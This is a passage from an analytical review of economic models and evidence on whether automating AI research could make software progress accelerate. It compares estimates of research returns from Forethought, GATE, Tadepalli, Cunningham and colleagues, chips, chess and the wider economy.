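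The equations in *GATE* use spending as their input, so its effective software returns are 0.14 divided by 0.32, or 0.44 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending. The same division gives 1.8 for hardware. Comparing the 1.25 with the threshold of 1 therefore overstates the acceleration that the default settings can produce. Software would accelerate only if each doubling of its efficiency led to about 2.3 doublings of research spending. The discount for money reflects how little extra labour extra spending buys, and it may not apply to AI systems that developers can copy.

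*GATE* also sets a ceiling on software efficiency, by default 10,000 times its 2025 level, though the accompanying text gives 100,000. The growth rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling, measured on a logarithmic scale. With a ceiling of 10,000, a hundredfold improvement would halve the growth rate that the research would otherwise produce.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five adjustments

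Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, relies more on judgement. It counts software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers improve by an equally useful amount. Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it to fit that definition and a world where the stock of chips has stopped growing.

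| Step | Change | r afterwards | Where the change comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns in computer vision | – | 1.4 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments suggest 1.7, studies of human productivity 2.5 |
| Developers improve models after the main training | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Experimental compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
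| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to work on | × 9/16 | 1.7 | OpenAI's 16-month doubling time for vision, in place of Epoch AI's 9 months |
| Easier improvements run out by about 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 | An assumed ceiling on software |

With the sizes Davidson and Houlden chose, the upward adjustments multiply the starting figure by almost 3 and the downward ones divide the result by more than 3, so the final value happens to be close to the starting figure. Using only the two measurements in the table, Epoch AI's 1.4 and the slower OpenAI doubling time, would give an r of about 0.8. Keeping the nine-month doubling time but making every other adjustment would give about 2.1.

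Their last adjustment is the only one that uses evidence from other fields. They note that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and infer that software may come to resemble the average field. They assume that r falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement in software and reaches zero at software's limits, about ten such improvements away. An r of 1.7 would then fall by 0.17 with each improvement, or about 0.5 in total by 2030.

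Davidson and Houlden allow for a threefold error either side of 1.2, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and spread the probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that range lies above 1, which is the basis for Forethought's estimate of about 60% that progress will accelerate once AI has fully automated AI research. That estimate depends on the chosen range, and centring the range on 0.8 would give about 40% by the same method.

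The r of 1.2 includes only the contribution of thinking to research. Davidson and Houlden give thinking and experiments equal weight, and their central values are λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. If experiments could grow along with AI labour, r would be 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4. Because they hold experimental compute constant, they use only half of λ, which lowers r to 1.2.

In Forethought's simulations, r keeps falling as software approaches its ceiling, so its starting value also determines how long the acceleration lasts. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, and progress then slows. If it starts at 2.4, it stays above 1 for 58% of the distance. Across all the simulations, Forethought puts the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%.

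### Models that add other feedback loops

Davidson and Houlden later wrote a 2026 working paper with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In its model, several technologies can improve one another, and economic growth can pay for more research. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the model uses a matrix to record how strongly each input, such as software or computing, speeds up the growth of every other input. Growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, exceeds 1.

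When Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI, it becomes a sum of three terms that must exceed 1. The first is the software loop, which equals r if AI does all the research and the supply of AI researchers grows in step with software efficiency. The second covers extra training compute and data that economic growth pays for, and the third covers extra compute for research. An r of 0.8 would therefore be enough if the second and third terms added more than 0.2. They leave these two economic loops out of their calibration, partly because the loops would be slower.

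The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies less on r. The takeoff forecast in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, starts with the time human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds them up, as Forethought describes it. The group estimates that an AI matching the best human programmers would speed up research 5-fold, and that one surpassing the best human researchers would speed it up 417-fold. Forethought gives about a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than the AI Futures Project's median scenario.

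The two forecasts differ partly in how they treat research judgement. Tadepalli notes that superhuman skill at choosing research directions is prominent in the AI Futures Project's work, while his own model treats it only as a gain in efficiency on one task.

### Cunningham and colleagues' threshold per capability point

In deriving the threshold r = 1, the earlier models assumed that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research AI companies get done each time their models improve. They measure improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if

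$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

where ε is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the index.

The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Each doubling of training compute goes with a score about 4.5 points higher, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

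The takeoff models set r at about 1. A 2024 study of language models found that the computing needed to reach a given standard falls by two thirds each year, so efficiency triples. The models assume that research effort also triples each year, because staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and computing grew about 3.3-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore 1, and ε has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

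To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They treat the early benefit of AI to research as roughly zero, since studies at the time had not shown a clear gain. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

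They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It also comes from a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the 16 points don't refer to exactly the same systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

If each index point adds 9% to research effort, doubling efficiency adds about 0.6 doublings of research effort, so r must exceed about 1.7 for progress to accelerate today. That threshold is higher than the 1 required under full automation because AI does only part of the research.

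The conclusion is sensitive to r. At Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls from 15% to 8%, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. Cunningham and colleagues list measures of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for training at small scale to 10-fold a year for all the techniques that go into a model. Dividing the logarithm of each by the logarithm of the same threefold growth in effort gives an r from 0.4 to 2.1.

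Another way to estimate ε is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. Running AI systems would have to take up at least half of all research spending for ε to reach the 15% threshold. Companies don't publish the share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

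This growth is one reason the 9% average may already be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that their model doesn't rule out this happening soon.

### Tadepalli's separate returns for efficiency and capability

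In Tadepalli's model, AI software can improve by doing its present tasks with less computing (efficiency) or by taking on tasks that only people could do before (capability). Each has its own returns figure. Both figures must exceed 1 for an explosion, and the lower one eventually determines how fast the software improves. The tasks that still need people limit what efficiency gains can achieve alone, and capability gains alone spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks.

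Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. For efficiency growth, Tadepalli averages four estimates and gives half the weight to the one that measures the cost of running models.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Improvement per year | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
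|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train vision models | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | – | 1.07 |

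*The last column is arithmetic on Tadepalli's growth rates, except for the final 1.07, which is his own figure.*

The lowest estimate has a large effect on the average, which would give returns of about 1.26 without it. The estimate comes from a study that attributed a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 mostly to changes that help more at larger scales, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain independent of scale.

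The division also mixes different periods, because staff growth is measured since late 2022, while three of the four efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012, when research effort probably grew more slowly. The same rate of progress in vision gave an r of about 1.45 when combined with Erdil and colleagues' count of vision researchers.

Capability returns take more steps to estimate, because nobody has a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He estimates from the completion times of 96 METR tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work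 that still needs people.

He then needs to know how much the tasks still done by humans hold back the others. No one has estimated this for AI research, so he borrows a value of 0.61 from *GATE*, on a scale where 0 means that extra work on some tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on others. This gives a capability return of 3.45. Using the lowest value in his range for either this number or the estimate of how task lengths are spread lowers the return to about 1.4, and using the lowest for both lowers it to about 0.5.

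#### Why 49% isn't a probability

Tadepalli runs the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges around his central values.

| | Central value | Median of the draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

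The median for capability is well below the central value because the ranges for two inputs extend further down than up. The capability and efficiency conditions both hold in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence, and nobody has shown that values within them are as likely as the simulation makes them. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development. By a rough calculation, dropping the lowest efficiency estimate and keeping the same spread would raise the share of draws in which efficiency returns exceed 1 from 56% to about 70%. The model also leaves out experimental compute. Its human-only share of research never reaches zero, so the 49% doesn't apply to a world in which AI does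 all the research.

#### Why efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty

Each draw either ends in an explosion or doesn't. Tadepalli calculates how much of the variation in that outcome would disappear if someone knew one input exactly. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it. The other five inputs account for another 24%, including 11% from the growth of research staff. The rest depends on combinations of inputs.

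Efficiency matters most because its returns are almost exactly at the threshold of 1, so a small change in the rate of efficiency progress changes whether an explosion happens. Capability returns are usually far enough above 1 that changing one of their inputs doesn't change the outcome. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

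The simulation probably understates this uncertainty. Tadepalli sets the spread for efficiency by averaging the error ranges of his four sources, which ignores how far the sources disagree. His simulated range, about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, excludes the 1.1-fold estimate that he included in the average.

Tadepalli concludes that efficiency is the better target for a government that wants to slow AI progress. In his model, lowering efficiency returns by about 6%, from the central estimate of 1.07 to 1, would rule out an explosion however fast capability improved. But if the true value is 1.9, returns would have to fall by nearly half.

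Tadepalli's efficiency returns are almost the same as the r of 1 in Cunningham and colleagues, although the two calibrations seem to disagree about whether an explosion would follow. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been since early 2025, with AI doing part of the work. Tadepalli's conditions describe where the loop is heading if automation keeps spreading at its recent pace, so progress could fail the test for an explosion today and still meet his conditions.

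### How the forecast changes with r

The effect of r on a forecast is easiest to see with λ set to 1, a fixed stock of chips and AI systems that already do all the research. Each time software efficiency doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by

$$2^{\,1 - 1/r}$$

The table applies this to five values of r: 5 from chip density, 0.3 from the US economy, and three from software. In every row, the first doubling takes one month.

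| r | Source | Growth rate after each doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain, λ = 1 | Time to a thousandfold gain, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chip density | × 1.74 | 2.3 months | 5.3 months |
| 1.2 | Forethought's median | × 1.12 | 6.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's efficiency returns | × 1.05 | 8.2 months | 9.4 months |
| 0.83 | Chess | × 0.87 | 21 months | 12 months |
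| 0.3 | US economy | × 0.20 | about 218,000 years | 17 years |

*All figures are arithmetic on the formula. The last column uses Forethought's median for how much faster progress goes when AI labour doubles and experimental compute stays fixed.*

At r = 5, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before, and software would pass any level within 2.4 months. At r = 0.3, the second doubling takes five months, the third about two years and the fourth more than ten years, so progress nearly stops after an eightfold improvement. The same equation therefore gives very different forecasts depending on whether one assumes that AI software behaves like chips or like the whole economy.

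At 1.07, growth accelerates, but slowly. The pace doubles only after about 15 doublings of efficiency, a roughly 40,000-fold improvement. That is beyond the default ceiling in *GATE*, so the pace would never double in a model with that ceiling.

The software values of r give forecasts that are much closer together with the exponent of 0.3. A thousandfold improvement takes 8.6 months at r = 1.2 and about 12 months at r = 0.83, although the first is an explosion and the second a slowdown. Over that range, the starting speed matters more than whether r is above or below 1. Forethought estimates that full automation would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Starting twice as fast halves every time in the table.

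At the fast end of the table, with r = 5 and λ = 1, the tenth doubling takes about five hours, and a developer would have to invent, test and deploy the improvement in that time. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the time needed to train a new model, for example, stops it from shrinking, progress can still be very fast but no longer follows the curve that a constant r above 1 implies.

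Ord also argues that the usual equation makes unlimited growth look easier to reach than it is. It raises A to a fixed power, so any growth faster than exponential must reach infinity at a definite date. Other plausible equations don't require this. If the yearly gain in A were proportional to A times its logarithm, A would outgrow any exponential but remain finite at every date. An r above 1, measured over a few doublings, can't show which equation will hold over the next twenty.

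## Whether results from chips and other fields apply to AI software

The research returns measured in chips and in the whole economy lead to opposite forecasts for AI software. Neither was measured in software, so anyone who uses one has to argue that software resembles chips or the economy as a whole.

### What other fields can rule out

Nearly every technology that Bloom and colleagues studied had a positive β. Chips are the most useful case because chip design, like software, is engineering, and chip density kept doubling for more than forty years. Progress can therefore stay exponential for a long time while ideas get harder to find. The chip record is also a reason to doubt any estimate of no diminishing returns in software.

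All the software estimates of β are positive. The chess data gave 0.48, *GATE* uses 0.32, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.25. Researchers still disagree over whether r for software is nearer 0.5 or 2, and a positive β is compatible with either.

Estimates of r vary widely across the other fields, from about 0.14 for corn to 5 for chips. If we treat software as one more draw from the same pool of technologies, we can combine the pool with the estimate for computer vision, which is 1.44 with a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42. With a pool of chips (5), seeds (0.2) and the US economy (0.3), the combined estimate is 1.40, close to the vision figure because the fields differ so much from each other. Without chips, the two remaining values are low and close together, and the combined estimate drops to 0.53.

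This calculation is crude because it covers only two or three fields and treats their values of r as if they shared a unit, which they don't. But it shows that the choice to include chips affects the comparison more than anything else.

Nobody has explained why research has yielded so much more in chips than in corn, so forecasters can't tell which field is the better guide to AI software. Growing demand for better chips may explain why companies did so much research, but it doesn't explain why each doubling of research produced five doublings of chip density.

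Measurements from software itself avoid the need to choose another field for comparison. But they describe past research by people whose hardware improved every year, and a software intelligence explosion would differ from that in several ways.

### Software progress while hardware grew

Each new generation of hardware may have made possible improvements that nobody could have found, or that would not have helped, on smaller machines. If so, researchers have had a steady supply of new ideas that were easy to find. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so that supply would stop, and an r estimated from past data would be too high.

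Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for this cuts r from about 3 to 1.7. They multiply r by 56%, the ratio between the two measured rates of progress in image recognition. The slower rate measures the fall in the computation needed to match a fixed standard, the performance of a 2012 program called AlexNet, so larger hardware should have contributed less to it. The two studies also cover different years and use different methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the effect of hardware.

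Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the same effect in language models. They began with a published estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to account for that gain one innovation at a time. They trained small models with and without each change, such as a newer way to encode word order, and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same standard.

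Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they made the best model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7 times, so improvements that look independent partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, including better training data, raises the total to about 76 times, still far short of 22,000.

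They attribute the gap to some algorithms helping more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a training run of $10^{15}$ operations and improves it a thousandfold in a run of $10^{25}$. The transformer seems to be such an algorithm. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy standard and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. In their fitted curves, the transformer's lead roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute.

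Extending those curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the transformer. Better advice on how to divide computing between a bigger model and more training data contributes a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Everything that works equally well at any scale contributes a factor of only 2.6. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,360. The lowest of Tadepalli's four efficiency estimates is based on an earlier version of the study, which had a total of 6,930.

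The estimate extrapolates a long way, from experimental runs of around $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ operations to 2023 runs of about $10^{22}$. Changing the gap between the two fitted slopes by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in every case, so that conclusion is much firmer than the 3,360-fold estimate.

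#### What this does to r

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The revised frontier figure is 2.1-fold. The growth rate at small scale was therefore 44% to 55% of the rate at the frontier, depending on which frontier figure is used. That is close to the 56% that Davidson and Houlden took from image recognition, though the two estimates come from different fields and methods.

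The same discount would lower Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate for language models from 1.89 to between 0.8 and 1.0. It would lower their estimate that counts both staff and computing from 0.96 to about 0.4 or 0.5.

Measured efficiency growth also depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose a company invents nothing and trains the same transformer design every year with more computing power. Its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's lead widens with scale, but wouldn't grow at all measured against an ordinary transformer. If its research staff grew 2.4-fold a year, dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency against the LSTM by that of staff would give an r of about 0.56, even though the research produced no new ideas.

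There are two reasons to think a discount of about half is too large. The first is that researchers mostly worked on what would help at the frontier, because that was where the money and the newest chips were. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if computing stopped growing, researchers (or AI systems) would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Only part of past research effort went into small-scale progress, so dividing that progress by all research effort understates r.

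Some evidence suggests that progress at small scale can be fast when people aim for it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is tiny by today's standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, engineers can also shorten training time without reducing the number of operations, by using the same chips more fully, and the 1.5-fold figure excludes such gains.

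The other reason is the chess estimate of 0.83, which contains little of this bias because it comes from play on fixed hardware. If fixed hardware more than halved r everywhere, this estimate should be well below the discounted estimates for vision and language, and it isn't. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one program.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the level of the algorithms, but that level counts only up to the amount of compute available. With 100 units of compute, capability can't exceed 10,000 however good the algorithms become. Even with an r of 3, the explosion would stop at a ceiling that only more chips could raise. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that the world works this way, and the GPT-2 figure suggests that it doesn't. Fixed hardware lowers r, probably by less than half,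 but nobody has measured the effect at the scale where AI companies now work.

### Research that needs experiments

Fixed hardware also limits the number of experiments, so the value of extra AI researchers depends on how well thinking can replace them.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing to staff by σ%. The table shows what different values of σ imply if AI multiplies research labour while experimental compute stays fixed.

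| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times | A hundred times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

*Research effort as a multiple of its starting level. All figures are arithmetic on the standard formula, with labour and computing given equal weight at the start.*

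With β above 0, a σ below 1 eventually stops an explosion, but the table shows that this can take a long time. If σ is 0.9, research effort can grow 512-fold before it reaches its limit, while if σ is 0.5, even an infinite supply of AI researchers only doubles it. So how far σ is below 1 matters, as well as whether it is below 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is the main attempt to measure σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Their method relies on the fact that computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. If companies minimise their costs, then

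$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p}$$

where K is experimental compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing. The slope of the line is σ. At σ = 1, a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing makes companies use ten times as much of it per person, which leaves the split of the budget unchanged. At 2.58 they use about 380 times as much.

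This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would make computing and labour good substitutes. Companies had shifted their budgets towards computing as it got cheaper, as companies do when one input can replace another.

In their other version, Whitfill and Wu measure the computing input by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest model. Leading models grew enormously between 2014 and 2024, so an experiment that was informative in 2016 may reveal little about the models of 2024. A single operation got cheaper, but the price of a near-full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their budgets towards computing, which now suggests that they can't do without it, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

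Both results held up in every variation tested. Even with margins of error widened to allow for poor data, both estimates are more than two standard errors from 1, one above and one below. The conflict comes from the two definitions of an experiment, so more data of the same kind would not settle it.

One argument against the version with raw computing is that adding the size of the largest model to the equation changed the answer completely, which should not happen if that version were correct. But the version with frontier experiments rests on worse data. Companies don't publish their experimental compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute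 on both sides of the equation, which helps to explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly.

Even the ratio of one third is in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. The level wouldn't affect σ if the ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was, and two such different figures for the same company and year give little reason for confidence.

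The effect on r could therefore range from none to decisive. In the intermediate case of σ = 1, labour's share of about a third at OpenAI would cut Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r from 1.89 to about 0.6 for language models and from 1.26 to about 0.4 for vision.

Better software doesn't obviously loosen the constraint. Whitfill and Wu observe that an improved algorithm reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion, so the number of frontier experiments a company can run stays the same. AI researchers could avoid this by learning to predict the results of large runs from small ones. If a run a thousandth of the size were a reliable guide, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many experiments. But small runs are least reliable for algorithms like the transformer, whose advantage hardly shows until the model is large.

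### Returns that steepen as a field matures

Davidson and Houlden's last adjustment, which takes about 0.5 off r, assumes that software's returns will fall steadily to zero over about ten tenfold improvements. Chip density went through more than six tenfold improvements between 1971 and 2014, so if chips had followed the same path towards an equally distant limit, their r would have dropped by well over half. The chip record can't show whether it did, because Bloom and colleagues assumed that density grew at a constant rate. But r averaged 5 over the whole period, which shows that a field can go through 20 doublings without its returns falling to the level of corn or the wider economy.

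As a young project like Stockfish matures, the ratio of its growth rates falls towards the true r, which looks like returns diminishing more steeply even if β never changed. The fitted estimates already correct for part of this fall, so subtracting a further allowance for maturity would count that part twice.

Steepening would lower r, but the amount of steepening is an assumption. If returns stayed flat and dropped only near the limits of what software can do, Davidson and Houlden's value of 1.7 would still hold in 2030.

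### AI researchers and human researchers

In historical estimates of r, doubling research effort means doubling the number of people or the money to pay them. AI systems add to research differently, and some of the differences raise r while others lower it.

Copies of a model keep their ability as they multiply, and they can also run faster on better software, which avoids some duplicated work. With λ at 0.4, a thousand researchers achieve only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast. If AI systems turned each doubling of efficiency into a doubling of speed, λ would in effect be 1. With the chess β of 0.48, r would rise from 0.83 to about 2. That is an upper limit, because experiments would still take as long as before, and identical copies may duplicate each other's ideas more than a varied group of people would.

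Ability matters as much as number, and the evidence on it is mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers on decisions that come up in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. AI companies' own tests also show models generally beating people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but show low success rates on complex debugging.

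If AI speeds up only some kinds of research, the gains run out sooner than r implies. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary parts whose costs add up. If each part accounts for half the cost and AI is good at improving only one, then even making that part free would only double the efficiency of the whole process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already runs at half a chip's theoretical top speed can get at most twice as fast. Historical estimates average over all the kinds of improvement that people worked on, including the ones AI is still bad at.

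The most direct evidence comes from a test that METR published in July 2026 on NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. Volunteers compete to speed up its training, so researchers can compare AI agents with people on the same task. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

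This suggests that agents pick the easy improvements and then run out of ideas, which would make r lower for AI labour than for human labour. But the agents' curve comes from a single run, and the human cost comes from interviews. A better model might also find improvements that this one missed, which a test of one model can't show. Both the direction and the size of the overall effect are therefore unknown.

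### Experiments that could separate the views

Ho and Whitfill argue that we have already learned most of what we can from statistics on past research, and would now learn more from experiments. They propose, among other things, giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each achieves. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well. Because such an experiment is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

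The last of those questions is useful because doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so a manager's estimate of 1.4 times the progress implies a λ of about 0.5.

The question about researchers alone is much less useful. By the table above, doubling labour raises effort 1.3-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.5-fold if it is 2.58, a difference too small for any survey of opinions to detect. With a hundred times the labour, effort rises 2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 35-fold if it is 2.58. With λ at 0.5, that would mean 1.4 times the progress or about 6 times. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it can run a hundred times as many AI agents. The version with AI labour is therefore better as well as cheaper, provided the agents can do the work.

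A longer version could measure β by having a team keep its staff and computing fixed, including the size of its training runs, and record how fast its software improves. If λ is 1, the rate of improvement after three doublings of efficiency would be about a third of its starting value with r at 2, and under 2% of its starting value with r at 0.5. Keeping computing fixed would also remove the effect of growing hardware, which no historical estimate can do, except perhaps the one for chess.

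Ho and Whitfill also propose finding out how much of past progress came from better training data, since they think a large share would make an explosion less likely. Cunningham and colleagues write that filtering the text a model first learns from seems to give a one-time gain, but that AI systems might be able to help make the data for later training. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and they describe the published estimates as highly uncertain.

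Ho and Whitfill also ask whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. If they do, researchers can make progress with little computing, and the constraints from both experiments and fixed hardware weaken. Gundlach and colleagues tested this at small scale. The changes made to the transformer after 2017 saved about the same proportion of computing at every size they tried, but the savings from the transformer itself varied with size. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. Only a handful of companies could repeat the test at full scale.

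In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomised trial of labour and computing among the missing data. METR's NanoGPT test is the closest thing so far, with AI agents as the labour. It varied how much the agents could spend, but the budget covered both running the AI and running the experiments, so the test can't show which of the two ran short.
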